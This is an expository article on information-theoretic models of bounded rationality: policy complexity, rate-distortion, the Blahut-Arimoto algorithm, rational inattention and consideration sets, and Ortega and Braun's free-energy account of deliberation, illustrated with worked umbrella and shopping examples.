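# Rate-distortion and information-bottleneck theories of decision making with limited information processing

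## Decisions, bits and full observation

Rate-distortion and information-bottleneck theories of decision making describe mathematically how an agent should act when it can use only part of the information available to it. In ordinary decision theory, the best action is the one with the highest expected utility, however much processing the agent needs to choose it. Rate-distortion and information-bottleneck theorists measure that processing in bits, as the strength of the statistical link between the agent's situation and its action. They then look for the behaviour with the highest expected utility after subtracting a penalty for the bits used. The mathematics comes from data compression, the study of how short a message can be when the receiver will accept some error. Neuroscientists, economists and machine-learning researchers have all adopted this approach.

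In blindfolded speedcubing, a player inspects a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves the cube from memory. The player can turn the cube and see every face during inspection. A cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions, roughly 2⁶⁵, so identifying one takes about 65 bits, where a bit is the answer to one well-chosen yes/no question. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) analyzed a world-record solve of 12.78 seconds, including about 5.5 seconds of inspection, and calculated that the player took in the position at 11.8 bits per second. The cone cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. In Zheng and Meister's survey, skilled typing and professional StarCraft also run at about 10 bits per second, though reading and object recognition reach 30 to 50.

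The figure of 10 bits per second depends on what the analyst counts as signal. For example, Zheng and Meister treat small variations in how hard a typist strikes the keys as noise. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026), Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the limit applies to deliberate cognition but not to the unconscious control of movement, which they say carries most of a person's information. Even if they are right, a person making a deliberate choice uses only a tiny share of the information the eyes deliver.

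A player of that speed who looks at the cube for one second takes in about 12 bits, enough to sort it into one of some 4,000 classes but not to tell apart the positions within a class. A half-solved cube doesn't count in competition, but in most tasks a rough answer has some value. The agent then has to choose which distinctions to keep and how to act on them. The general problem is to find the best way to act when using information takes time or other resources.

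### The decision problem

The usual model of an agent that acts repeatedly is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, illustrates it with a robot that collects empty cans in an office. An MDP has

- states, the situations the agent can be in (the robot's battery is high or low);
- actions, what the agent can do there (search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, go and recharge);
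- transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′ (a search on a low battery may leave it low or run it flat);
- rewards R(s,a,s′), the number the agent receives for the step (one per can, and −3 when someone has to rescue the robot).

A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, an agent might always search when its battery is high, and when the battery is low, recharge with probability 0.9 and search otherwise. The value of a state under a policy, V^π(s), is the expected total reward from that state onward. In a maze where every step until the exit gives a reward of −1, the value of a square is minus the expected number of steps left to the exit.

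Values in neighbouring states constrain one another, and the Bellman equation states how:

V^π(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) [ R(s,a,s′) + γ V^π(s′) ]

The value of a state is the average reward for the next step plus γ times the average value of the state it leads to. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The textbook's example is a five-by-five grid on which a walker moves north, south, east or west at random, with γ = 0.9. The four squares around the centre have values 2.3, 0.4, −0.4 and 0.7, which average 0.75, and a step from the centre earns no reward. The centre's value is therefore 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, and the book's grid shows 0.7. Fixing the first action removes the first average from the equation and gives the value of an action in a state, Q^π(s,a).

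Solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest value. Tishby and Polani observe in *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions* that this standard framework ignores the information processing needed to carry the policy out. Under this framework, a policy that must distinguish a million states ranks above one that distinguishes two, even if its value is only a hundredth of a point higher.

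### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

Penalizing such distinctions requires a unit for measuring them. Suppose a commuter looks at the sky each morning and decides whether to take an umbrella. It rains on half of all days. She takes the umbrella with probability 0.9 on rainy days and 0.1 on dry days.

Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is before anyone observes it:

H(S) = −Σ_s p(s) log p(s)

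With base-2 logarithms, the weather has an entropy of 1 bit per day. If rain fell on one day in ten, the entropy would be only 0.47 bits, because a guess of "dry" would usually be right.

KL divergence, also called relative entropy, compares two distributions over the same outcomes:

D(p‖q) = Σ_x p(x) log [ p(x) / q(x) ]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from q is the average extra code length that results from using a code built for q when p is the true distribution. Suppose a commuter takes her umbrella on half of all days. Her default policy, the action probabilities she starts from before she looks at the sky, is then fifty-fifty. On a rainy day she takes the umbrella with probability 0.9 and leaves it with probability 0.1, so the divergence from the default is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or 0.53 bits. Divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions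 are the same. It is infinite when p gives some chance to an outcome that q rules out, so if the default excludes an action, she cannot take that action under any finite limit on information.

Mutual information is the average number of bits that one variable reveals about another. Between states and actions it is the average, over states, of the divergence between what the agent does in that state and what it does overall:

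I(S;A) = Σ_s p(s) Σ_a π(a|s) log [ π(a|s) / p(a) ], where p(a) = Σ_s p(s) π(a|s)

Dry days give the same result as rainy ones, so the commuter's figure is again 0.53 bits. It would be 1 bit if her choice always matched the weather, and 0 if she carried the umbrella every day, however carefully she had studied the clouds. The measure is symmetric, so someone who sees only whether she carries the umbrella learns 0.53 bits about the weather.

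Under a given policy this quantity is the policy complexity. *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* treats a policy as a communication channel, with the state as its input and the action as its output. Policy complexity is then the amount of information the channel carries. It cannot exceed the entropy of the actions, so an agent with four possible actions uses at most two bits per choice, even if its state is a photograph. The cube player's 65 bits are spread over many turns. A successful solve conveys all of them, because a sequence of turns that solves one position solves no other.

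Using natural logarithms gives these quantities in nats instead of bits. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the commuter's 0.53 bits are 0.37 nats. Nats are convenient when formulas contain exponentials, so the penalty on information, 1/β, is expressed per nat. The parameter β is called the inverse temperature, a name from physics. When β is large, this penalty is small.

### From tolerated error to lost reward

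Claude Shannon had already solved a closely related problem for messages. Shannon (1959), in *Coding Theorems for a Discrete Source With a Fidelity Criterion*, considered a source that emits letters and a table of costs, or distortions, for reproducing one letter as another. He showed that each tolerated level of average distortion has its own minimum rate. In modern notation, with X the original and X̂ the reproduction, the rate-distortion function is

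R(D) = the smallest I(X;X̂) over all encodings p(x̂|x) whose average distortion is at most D

The rate is an average per letter, and in general a coder gets close to it only by handling long blocks of letters together.

Suppose the commuter's neighbour cannot see the sky and she sends him a daily report, which may be wrong on some share of days. Rain and dry being equally likely, Shannon's function gives these minimum rates:

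| Wrong reports tolerated | Bits per day | Nats per day |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| 1% | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| 0% | 1 | 0.69 |

Raising accuracy from the 50% of a blind guess to 60% takes 0.03 bits, while raising it from 90% to 100% takes 0.47. Information therefore has diminishing returns, and *Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026) develops a theory of the consumer along these lines, in which the first economic decision is how much of the economy to resolve. The commuter's umbrella habit, which is wrong one day in ten, uses 0.53 bits, the minimum for that accuracy.

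All this presupposes a distortion table, and somebody has to write it. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, saw this as the main weakness of rate-distortion theory. Their example is speech. A transcript has far less entropy than the sound wave, by orders of magnitude, and keeps every word, but no one can write down the distortion function over sound waves that would lead a compressor to keep the words and drop the rest. Their remedy is to name a second variable Y, here the transcript, and to keep whatever the signal X reveals about it. The compressed version X̃ should minimise

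I(X̃;X) − β I(X̃;Y)

where the first term is the cost of the summary and the second its relevance. Nobody has to supply a distortion table, because one falls out of the optimisation: the distortion between a signal x and its summary x̃ turns out to be the KL divergence between the predictions of Y that each supports. Two signals can share a summary cheaply if they foretell the same thing. The choice of mutual information for both terms rested at first on intuition. As *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) recounts, a link to a standard compression problem came later, with a loss that charges a forecaster the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened.

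Deciding what information matters is easier for an agent than for a speech engineer, because the agent's rewards already determine it. Tishby and Polani use the agent's actions as the indicator of relevance, and call the information that lets the agent reach a given level of reward "valuable information". Lost reward then replaces error as the measure, and it can distinguish between habits with the same error rate. Suppose the commuter loses ten units of reward when she gets soaked and one when she carries an umbrella unnecessarily. If she never looks at the sky, she is wrong half the time whether she always carries the umbrella or never does, but she loses an average of half a unit a day if she always carries it and five if she never does.

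*Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) applies the same substitution to the memory of AI agents, defining distortion as the loss in decision quality. If, for any two histories in a set, every available action loses more than the tolerated amount after at least one of them, the agent must store something different for each history. Otherwise it would act the same way after two of them and exceed the tolerance after at least one. The memory must therefore hold at least as many bits as the base-2 logarithm of the number of histories in the set. Histories that call for the same action can share a record, even if they differ in other ways.

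For a single decision with utility U(s,a), the whole problem now fits on one line. The agent maximises

Σ_s p(s) Σ_a π(a|s) U(s,a) − (1/β) I(S;A)

which is expected utility minus the priced policy complexity. Shannon's problem has the same form: Tishby and colleagues write it as minimising information plus β times distortion, and dividing by −β gives the expression above with negative distortion as the utility. Some researchers fix a budget in place of a price. In *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, for example, the agent has a capacity C that policy complexity may not exceed. If the best policy needs more than C, the agent has to compress it, which means letting its actions depend less on the state. The policy that maximises the priced objective has a simple exponential form.

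### What full observation means

Sutton and Barto require the state in an MDP to include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. They call this the Markov property and present it as a restriction on what counts as a state, more than on the kind of process one can model. The position of a Rubik's Cube has this property. How the cube reached its current position makes no difference to solving it, so a player who sees the position doesn't need to remember how the cube was scrambled.

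A decision problem is fully observed when the current state, in this sense, is available to the agent in principle. That simplifies the accounting. An agent could in general let its action depend on the state and on everything that came before, and the information it uses then splits into two parts:

I(state and past; action) = I(state; action) + I(past; action | state)

The second part is the information the past contributes once the state is known. Any agent whose actions depend on its past in this way can be replaced with one that, at each time step, picks actions in each state with the same frequencies but ignores how it got there. The average rewards stay the same, because rewards and transitions depend only on states and actions, and the second part drops to zero. The bits needed to encode the past therefore reduce to those needed to encode the state, except where an agent with its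 own memory can reuse bits it has already encoded.

An agent that cannot observe part of the state, such as a poker player who cannot see the other hands, has to infer what it can from the history of play, and more processing capacity will not reveal the hidden cards. An agent with full observation has access to the whole state and is limited only by how much of that information it can use.

Tishby and Polani point out that a finite bit budget turns a fully observed problem into an implicitly hidden one, since the agent ends up acting on a partial view. The budget sets how much information the view contains but not which information, so the agent gets the best view of that size. No fixed sensor with the same bandwidth can do better. However, the theorist computes the best view from what Tishby and Polani call an "eagle's eye" perspective, with access to the complete state, and the agent's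 bit budget does not include that computation.

### Other ways to be boundedly rational

Bounded rationality is decision making under limits of time, memory or computation, and the bit-counting approach is one of several ways to study it. The economist Herbert Simon, who started the subject, proposed satisficing, which means searching until an option meets an aspiration level and then stopping. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, explain why this is so much easier than optimising. Checking that an option is good enough requires looking only at that option, while checking that it is the best requires comparing it with all the others. Their own theory includes a version of satisficing in which an agent samples options at random and accepts each with a probability that depends on its utility.

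A second tradition has the agent maximise utility U minus C, the computation cost of its own reasoning. Ortega and colleagues think this fails as a definition of bounded rationality. Maximising the difference, U′ = U − C, is another ordinary optimisation problem, usually a harder one, and solving it takes computation that U′ leaves out. Including that computation creates a further problem, and so on without end. They accept that agents can usefully reason about their own reasoning, and object only to making that the foundation of bounded rationality. Their alternative represents all the agent's limits with one number, the inverse temperature α. This is a strong assumption, and they acknowledge that it is central.

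The closest rival to the information account is bounded optimality, which Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian set out in 1995. It defines the optimal agent as the best program that a given machine can run, so it takes computation into account, whereas policy complexity measures only how much actions depend on states. The two can rank the same rules in opposite orders. Suppose an agent sees a random whole number below a million, and one rule is to press a button if the number is odd, while another is to press it if the number is prime. The odd-number rule has a policy complexity of 1 bit. The prime-number rule has a policy complexity of about 0.4 bits, because fewer than 8% of those numbers are prime, but almost any program would need more computation to follow it.

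## One decision with a price on information

Policy complexity, I(S;A), measures how much an agent's behaviour in each state differs from its average behaviour across states. If the agent changes its behaviour in one state, the average changes, and so does the difference between that average and its behaviour in every other state. Maximising expected utility minus (1/β) I(S;A) therefore seems to require choosing the behaviour in all states together. The problem becomes much easier if the average behaviour is treated as a separate variable to optimise.

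### Why the best default is the agent's own average

Suppose the agent starts from some default policy q(a), and pays in each state for its divergence from that default. The logarithm inside the divergence splits in two:

log [π(a|s)/q(a)] = log [π(a|s)/p(a)] + log [p(a)/q(a)]

Here p(a) is the agent's average behaviour. Averaging both sides over states and actions gives

Σ_s p(s) D(π(·|s)‖q) = I(S;A) + D(p‖q)

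The left side is the agent's average divergence from the default q. It exceeds the policy complexity by the divergence between the agent's average behaviour and the default, which is zero only when the two are the same. Gottwald and Braun (2018) point out in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* that the best default is therefore the agent's average behaviour, and that the average divergence then equals the mutual information.

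A default works like a code for actions, and a good code has short codewords for frequent actions. An agent that takes one of two actions 94% of the time would use 0.67 more bits per choice with a fifty-fifty default than with a default that matched those frequencies.

### The exponential policy

Since mutual information is the smallest bill over all defaults, the agent can maximise over the policy and the default together and reach the same answer. With the default held fixed, the states no longer interact. In state s the agent maximises

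Σ_a π(a|s) U(s,a) − (1/β) Σ_a π(a|s) log [π(a|s)/q(a)]

subject to its probabilities adding up to one. Setting the derivative with respect to π(a|s) to zero gives

U(s,a) − (1/β) ( log [π(a|s)/q(a)] + 1 ) − ν(s) = 0

where ν(s) is the multiplier that enforces the sum. Solving for π(a|s) gives q(a)e^{βU(s,a)} times a factor that doesn't depend on the action, and this factor has to be whatever makes the probabilities add up. Putting in the best default, q = p, completes the solution:

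π(a|s) = p(a) e^{βU(s,a)} / Z(s), where Z(s) = Σ_a p(a) e^{βU(s,a)}

p(a) = Σ_s p(s) π(a|s)

Peng, Genewein and colleagues (2018), in *An information-theoretic on-line update principle for perception-action coupling*, call these equations self-consistent, because the policy depends on the default and the default on the policy. The odds between two actions are easier to read than the probabilities:

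π(a|s)/π(b|s) = [p(a)/p(b)] × e^{β(U(s,a) − U(s,b))}

The agent starts with its habitual odds of choosing one action over another and multiplies them by e^β for each unit of utility by which the first action is better. At β = 3, each unit multiplies the odds by about 20.

Substituting the solution back into the objective gives (1/β) Σ_s p(s) log Z(s), where the only unknown is the default. An agent with four actions therefore has only three free numbers to find, even if there are a million states.

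The derivative of Σ_s p(s) log Z(s) with respect to p(a) says whether an action deserves more probability. Call it the action's score:

G(a) = Σ_s p(s) e^{βU(s,a)} / Z(s)

Moving a little probability from action b to action a helps if G(a) is greater than G(b), so at the optimum all the actions in use have the same score. The average score weighted by p(a) is always 1, so that common score is 1. An action the agent never takes must score 1 or less, or the agent would gain by starting to take it. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2018), in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets and Stochastic Choice*, proved that these conditions, together with the exponential form, are necessary and sufficient for an optimum.

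### The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

There is usually no closed formula for the default. The standard way to compute it comes from information theory, where Blahut (1972), in *Computation of channel capacity and rate-distortion functions*, defined the rate-distortion function as a double minimum. With utility in place of distortion, it is a double maximum, over the policy and the default, and the algorithm takes turns between them:

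1. Choose β, and choose a starting default p(a) that gives every action some probability. Equal probabilities will do.
2. For each state, compute Z(s) = Σ_a p(a) e^{βU(s,a)}.
3. Update the policy: π(a|s) = p(a) e^{βU(s,a)} / Z(s).
4. Update the default to the new policy's average: p(a) = Σ_s p(s) π(a|s).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the default stops changing.

Step 3 finds the best policy for the current default, and step 4 finds the best default for the current policy, so the objective never decreases. It also has no local maximum below the global one, because with the best policy for each default, it is concave in the default probabilities. Z(s) is a weighted sum of those probabilities, the logarithm of such a sum is concave, and an average of concave functions is concave. Concavity also implies that after step 3 the objective is within (G − 1)/β of its maximum, where G is the highest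 score of any action, so the iteration can stop when this bound is small enough.

One full round multiplies each action's probability by its score, so an action that starts at zero stays at zero, however good it is. Peng and colleagues therefore require the starting default to give some probability to every action the optimum uses. Always taking the same action satisfies both self-consistent equations, even if that action is a poor one. The guarantee of a global optimum also requires a single decision step. Gottwald and Braun found that the corresponding iteration for a chain of decision steps can end in a local optimum.

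*A Comment on Rational Inattention with Arbitrary Choice Sets* (Engh, 2026) interprets the iteration economically. The logarithm of an action's score measures the gain from shifting probability towards that action, so each round increases the objective. In the paper's example, a junior associate at a Wall Street firm decides each evening how many hours to be at work and then, after reading up on the markets, which hours. The algorithm corresponds to raising or lowering the total while always choosing the best hours for that total.

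### A rare state

Suppose the commuter moves to a dry town, where 90% of days are dry (state 1) and 10% are rainy (state 2). Leaving the umbrella at home matches state 1, and carrying it matches state 2. The matching action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. If she never looks at the sky and never carries the umbrella, her average reward is 0.9 and she uses 0 bits of information.

Whether she should ever carry it depends on the score of that action when its probability is zero. In that case Z is e^β on dry days and 1 on rainy days, so the umbrella stays at home as long as

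0.9 e^{−β} + 0.1 e^{β} ≤ 1

Multiplying by 10e^β and rearranging gives (e^β − 1)(e^β − 9) ≤ 0. For positive β, this holds exactly when e^β is at most 9, so she ignores the weather whenever β is below the threshold ln 9 ≈ 2.20.

Above the threshold both actions score 1, and solving those two equations gives the probability of carrying the umbrella, averaged over all days:

p(umbrella) = [0.1(1 + e^β) − 1] / (e^β − 1)

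| β | Carries umbrella, all days | Carries umbrella, rainy days | Reward | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.900 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 0.028 | 0.26 | 0.924 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.058 | 0.55 | 0.953 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.085 | 0.84 | 0.982 | 0.34 |
| 6 | 0.098 | 0.98 | 0.998 | 0.44 |
| no limit | 0.100 | 1 | 1 | 0.47 |

At β = 3, the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm starts from equal probabilities and moves the umbrella's share from 0.5 to 0.138, 0.083, 0.069 and 0.063 as it converges to 0.058. At β = 2, the umbrella's score is 0.86 when its share is close to zero, so the share then shrinks by about 14% a round and approaches zero without reaching it.

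At β = 3, most of her mistakes fall on the rare rainy days. She chooses correctly on 99.7% of dry days but only 55% of rainy ones. Yet she is right 95.3% of the times she carries the umbrella and 95.3% of the times she leaves it at home. This figure is e^β/(1 + e^β), which doesn't depend on how often it rains. At β = ln 9 the formula gives 90%. In her old town, where it rained on half of all days, she was right that often using 0.53 bits a day, while in the dry town she is right that often at the same β without checking the sky.

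### The trade-off curve

The trade-off curve shows the highest expected utility that the agent can reach with each amount of information. In the dry town it starts at 0.9 for 0 bits, passes 0.953 at 0.19 bits, and reaches 1 at 0.47 bits, the entropy of the weather. After that it is flat, because the agent already knows the weather.

The curve is concave. If an agent follows each of two policies on the curve half the time, choosing between them independently of the state, the mixture's expected utility is the average of theirs. Its policy complexity is at most the average of theirs, because mutual information is convex in the policy. The curve therefore lies on or above the straight line between any two of its points.

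Its slope is the utility gained per additional nat of information. An agent facing a price of 1/β per nat acquires information until the slope falls to 1/β. At β = 3, that is a third of a unit of reward per nat, or 0.23 per bit. In the dry town the slope at zero information is 1/ln 9, about 0.46 per nat, so an agent facing any higher price acquires none. In her old town the slope at zero is infinite, so she acquires a little information at any price. *Choice at Finite Capacity* correctly describes the price as the multiplier on an information budget, but in one of its propositions information falls as β rises. The table correctly shows it rising, since a higher β means a lower price.

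If an agent has a fixed information budget instead of a price, it has to find the β at which it uses the whole budget. It can do this by running the algorithm at many values of β. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) avoid these repeated runs in *Variations on a Theme by Blahut and Arimoto* by adjusting β with a one-dimensional search in each iteration.

### Rational inattention

Economists reached the same problem from a different starting point. Christopher Sims proposed in papers from 1998 and 2003 that prices and spending may react slowly to news because people have a limited capacity to process information. His approach, called rational inattention, assumes that people choose what to pay attention to as sensibly as they choose everything else.

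*Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) gives the version for choosing among a list of options. The decision maker has beliefs about each option's payoff but doesn't know it, and can investigate before choosing. An investigation produces a signal, and the decision maker can design any signal, about any of the options and with any precision. The signal's cost is a price λ times the expected reduction in entropy from seeing it, which is the mutual information between payoffs and signal. After seeing the signal, the decision maker takes the option with the highest expected payoff.

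This problem includes signals and beliefs, but it reduces to the one above, the agent with a priced policy, with λ = 1/β. Matějka and McKay prove that an optimal decision maker never receives two different signals that lead to the same action, because merging them would keep the payoff the same and lower the information cost. Each action therefore corresponds to one signal, so the signals can be dropped from the problem, and the cost becomes the mutual information between the state and the action. *Rational Inattention and Rate Distortion Theory* (Denti, Marinacci and Montrucchio, 2018) translates other tools of rate-distortion theory into the economists' language in the same way.

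The solution matters to economists because of its resemblance to the multinomial logit, the formula they most often use to predict which of several products people will buy. In a logit, the probability of each option is proportional to the exponential of its payoff. Matějka and McKay write their own solution as

probability of option i = e^{(v_i + α_i)/λ} / Σ_j e^{(v_j + α_j)/λ}

where v_i is the payoff and α_i = λ log p(i) is a bonus for options that looked good in advance. The bonuses are the default policy in another form. They are endogenous, meaning that the decision maker's beliefs and the price of information determine them and the analyst can't choose them freely. If the options are interchangeable before any investigation, the bonuses are equal and the ordinary logit is left.

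The logit already had two justifications. One adds random noise from the extreme value distribution to each payoff, but Matějka and McKay note that nobody has given a clear reason for choosing that distribution. The other, due to Duncan Luce, assumes that the ratio of two options' probabilities never depends on what else is available. Gérard Debreu objected to Luce's assumption in 1960 with an example that is now told with buses. A traveller who is indifferent between a bus and a train takes each half the time. If a second bus that differs only in colour is added, the logit gives each of the three vehicles a third, so the train's share falls even though the traveller has no new reason to avoid it.

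A rationally inattentive traveller knows beforehand that the two buses are equivalent, and treats them as one option. The probability of taking the train stays at one half, and any split of the other half between the buses is equally good. Gottwald and Braun describe the solution of the priced problem as unique, which isn't quite right when options are duplicates.

A price and a budget also lead to different predictions when the stakes change. Doubling every payoff at a fixed price has the same effect as doubling β. The commuter at β = 2 ignores the weather, but if being right paid 2 instead of 1, she would act as if β were 4 and use 0.34 bits. With a fixed budget, she would use the same number of bits whatever the stakes. Matějka and McKay explain that the two are indistinguishable within a single problem, because how choices vary with the state depends only on the marginal cost of information.

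The price may also vary with the situation. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) treats it as a function of observed circumstances, on the grounds that clearly organised information takes little effort to use, and explains how to estimate it from choices between two alternatives.

### Options that the agent never considers

Marketing researchers have long reported that shoppers, like the person who leaves the umbrella unused, ignore some options entirely. They choose from a short list called the consideration set. Most models take this list as given, but Caplin and colleagues derive it from the price of information and the shopper's beliefs, using the condition that an unused action scores at most 1.

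Their simplest case has several products, exactly one of them good. The good product is worth 1 and the others 0. The shopper considers products in order of their chance of being the good one, and a list of K products is complete when the next product's chance is no greater than

(combined chance of the K products on the list) / (K − 1 + e^β)

With a list of one, whose chance is 0.9, and a candidate with chance 0.1, this gives e^β = 9 again.

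Caplin and colleagues work through an example with ten products, each 0.8 times as likely as the one before to be the good one. At β = 1 the shopper considers three. The first four products have chances of 22.4%, 17.9%, 14.3% and 11.5%. With three on the list, the cutoff for adding another is 11.6%, so the fourth just misses. The shopper buys the first three 54%, 32% and 14% of the time. Whichever one the shopper buys, it is the good product 31% of the time. There is a 45% chance that the good product is among the seven left out, and the shopper learns nothing about them.

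A product can drop off the list and then return as information gets cheaper. In another of their examples, a safe product is worth 5.5, and each of five risky products is equally likely to be worth 10 or nothing, independently of the others. When a nat costs 30, the shopper always buys the safe product. At 20 the shopper sometimes buys a risky one. At 2 the safe product disappears from the list, and at 1 it comes back. The safe product is the best choice only if all five risky ones are worthless, which happens one time in 32. At a price of 1, it is worthwhile for the shopper to detect when this happens and buy the safe product. At a price of 20, the shopper buys the safe product to avoid paying for information, and the chance that all the risky ones are worthless when they do is only about 4%.

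Adding an option can even make another option more likely to be chosen. Matějka and McKay construct a case in which one action pays 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, and a safe action pays ½ in both. Suppose state 1 has probability 0.9 and β = 1. The agent always takes the safe action. Now add a gamble that pays 10 in state 1 and −10 in state 2. The agent has to find out the state before taking the gamble, and when the state turns out to be 2, it takes the action that pays 1. It now takes that action about one time in ten and never takes the safe one. Models in which people maximise a randomly varying utility cannot produce this, because in them a new option never makes an old one more likely to be chosen.

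So analysts who estimate payoffs from one menu can't carry the default, p(a), over to another, because they would miss these effects.

### Continuous choices and consumer demand

Shoppers also decide how much to buy, which isn't a choice from a short list. Engh's 2026 comment extends the results to arbitrary sets of actions by splitting the problem in two. The inner problem fixes the agent's average behaviour and finds the best way to match actions to states, with a penalty on mutual information. This is the Schrödinger bridge problem, for which fast methods exist. The outer problem chooses the average. If the set of actions is compact and utility at any point may jump above nearby values but not below them, an optimal policy exists, and both the exponential form and the score condition carry over. The practical benefit is modest, as Engh says, because no finite data set can determine a continuum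 of choice probabilities. The result does justify modelling a continuous choice as a very long list.

*Choice at Finite Capacity* applies the exponential policy to baskets of goods. Given her income and the prices, a consumer picks at random among the baskets she can afford, with probability proportional to a default weight times e^{βU}. The paper's main result concerns the Slutsky matrix, which records how purchases of each good respond to each price when the consumer's income is adjusted to offset the price change. In textbook theory the matrix is symmetric, and an increase in a good's price never raises compensated demand for it. Economists treat these properties as signs that a consumer is maximising utility.

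For the limited consumer, the Slutsky matrix equals −β times the marginal value of wealth times the covariance matrix of her purchases. Covariance matrices are symmetric and positive semidefinite, so the Slutsky matrix has its textbook properties at every level of capacity. As β grows, it approaches the classical matrix. The derivation works even if U has nothing to do with what the consumer wants. Passing the Slutsky test is therefore weaker evidence of rational preferences than it seems, at least for consumers who choose by this exponential rule.

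The default in this theory, however, is a fixed weighting of baskets, not the consumer's own average. This makes little difference if prices move within a range she is used to, because her average already reflects that range. If the overall pattern of prices changes permanently, a consumer with a mutual-information penalty will also change her default, and the formula omits that adjustment.

### Three objectives that look alike

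Researchers write down three different penalties that all lead to an exponential policy, and often call all of them information costs.

- **An entropy bonus** adds (1/β) times the entropy of the agent's action in each state. Reinforcement-learning researchers use it to keep a learner trying different actions. The policy is π(a|s) ∝ e^{βU(s,a)}.
- **KL from a fixed default** subtracts (1/β) times the average divergence from a default φ(a) that someone has specified. The policy is π(a|s) ∝ φ(a) e^{βU(s,a)}.
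- **Mutual information** subtracts (1/β) times the policy complexity. The policy is π(a|s) ∝ p(a) e^{βU(s,a)}, where p(a) is the agent's own average.

The entropy bonus is a special case of penalising divergence from a fixed default. With N actions, the divergence from a uniform default is log N minus the entropy, so penalising that divergence and rewarding entropy differ only by a constant. Mutual information differs from both because its default adapts.

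The difference is clearest for an agent that always takes the same action. Its policy complexity is zero, but it gets the smallest possible entropy bonus. Under a fixed default φ, its penalty is log 1/φ(a), which is small if the default favours action a and large if it doesn't.

The dry town puts numbers on this. Bits in the table are policy complexity, whichever penalty produced the policy:

| Penalty | β = 2: reward | β = 2: bits | β = 3: reward | β = 3: bits |
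|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | 0.881 | 0.19 | 0.953 | 0.30 |
| KL from a fixed 90/10 default | 0.932 | 0.12 | 0.964 | 0.25 |
| Mutual information | 0.900 | 0 | 0.953 | 0.19 |

With the entropy bonus at β = 2, the commuter looks at the sky and still does worse than if she had never looked, because the bonus also rewards her for carrying the umbrella on some dry days. She could have earned 0.951 with the same 0.19 bits. At β = 3 she earns as much as she would with the mutual-information policy, but uses 50% more information. The policy with the 90/10 default lies close to the trade-off curve at both prices, because its default happens to resemble sensible behaviour in this town. It earns more than the mutual-information policy at the same β only because it uses more bits.

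The two objectives also treat duplicate actions differently. If the commuter gets a second, identical umbrella, it counts as a separate action under an entropy bonus. She then carries an umbrella more often on dry days, and at β = 3 her reward falls from 0.953 to 0.916. With a mutual-information penalty, the second umbrella affects neither how often she carries one nor her reward.

Engh (2025), in *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics*, connects the fixed default with mutual information in a single rule. His consumer pays to find out which option suits her circumstances and also to find the option among everything on display. In the notation used here, the cost is 1/β times I(S;A) + η D(p‖φ), where φ is the mix of options that the consumer would come across without trying, and the policy is

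π(a|s) ∝ φ(a)^η p(a)^{1−η} e^{βU(s,a)}

With η = 0 this is rational inattention, and with η = 1 it is KL from a fixed default. For any η above zero, there is a single optimal policy, and it gives some probability to every option on display, even one that is worse than another in all circumstances, because the penalty for ruling it out completely would be too large. Unused actions and consideration sets occur only at η = 0, where the default can exclude an option altogether. Engh shows how to estimate η from what happens when a new product enters the market, so sales data could be used to test whether shoppers truly ignore some options.

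Which penalty fits depends on where the default comes from. An agent that meets the same mix of states many times can adapt its default to them, and mutual information is the right penalty once it has done so. If the mix has just changed, the agent still has its old default, and KL from that fixed default is the better penalty. When the agent decides only once, in one known state, there are no other states to average over, so mutual information is zero whatever the agent does. Any penalty for deliberating then has to be measured from a default that already existed.

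## Ortega and Braun's free energy and the cost of deliberating

Suppose an agent faces a thousand closed boxes, one of which holds a prize. It knows its situation, so its policy complexity is zero whatever it does. Choosing well is still hard, because the agent has to open boxes to find out which one is best. Between 2009 and 2015 Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun, later with several co-authors, developed a theory of this kind of effort. They measure deliberation by how far it moves the agent from its default policy, Q, to the policy it finally acts on, P. The agent behaves as if it maximised

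E[U] − (1/β) KL(P‖Q)

where KL(P‖Q) is the divergence of P from Q. They call this quantity the free energy, after its counterpart in physics. Their papers use the letter α sometimes for the inverse temperature and sometimes for its reciprocal. Here β is always the inverse temperature.

### Reasoning about the cost of reasoning

An agent that subtracts the cost of thinking from its payoff runs into the regress already described, because working out that cost has a cost of its own. Ortega and colleagues conclude that no agent can fully account for its own resources for deliberation.

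Their solution is an agent that doesn't weigh effort. It tries to maximise U until it is interrupted at a moment it cannot predict, then acts on whatever answer it has. Formally, this is a one-player game of incomplete information, in which the player doesn't know its exact payoff. Nature secretly picks one penalty from a list C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on. The agent produces solutions to U − C₁, U − C₂ and so on in turn, and stops when it reaches the penalty that nature picked. Anytime algorithms similarly keep an answer ready and improve it as long as they run. An observer who sees only the final choice can describe it as the best trade-off between utility and effort. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Lee, 2014) states explicitly that the agent may not reason about the cost of its own deliberation.

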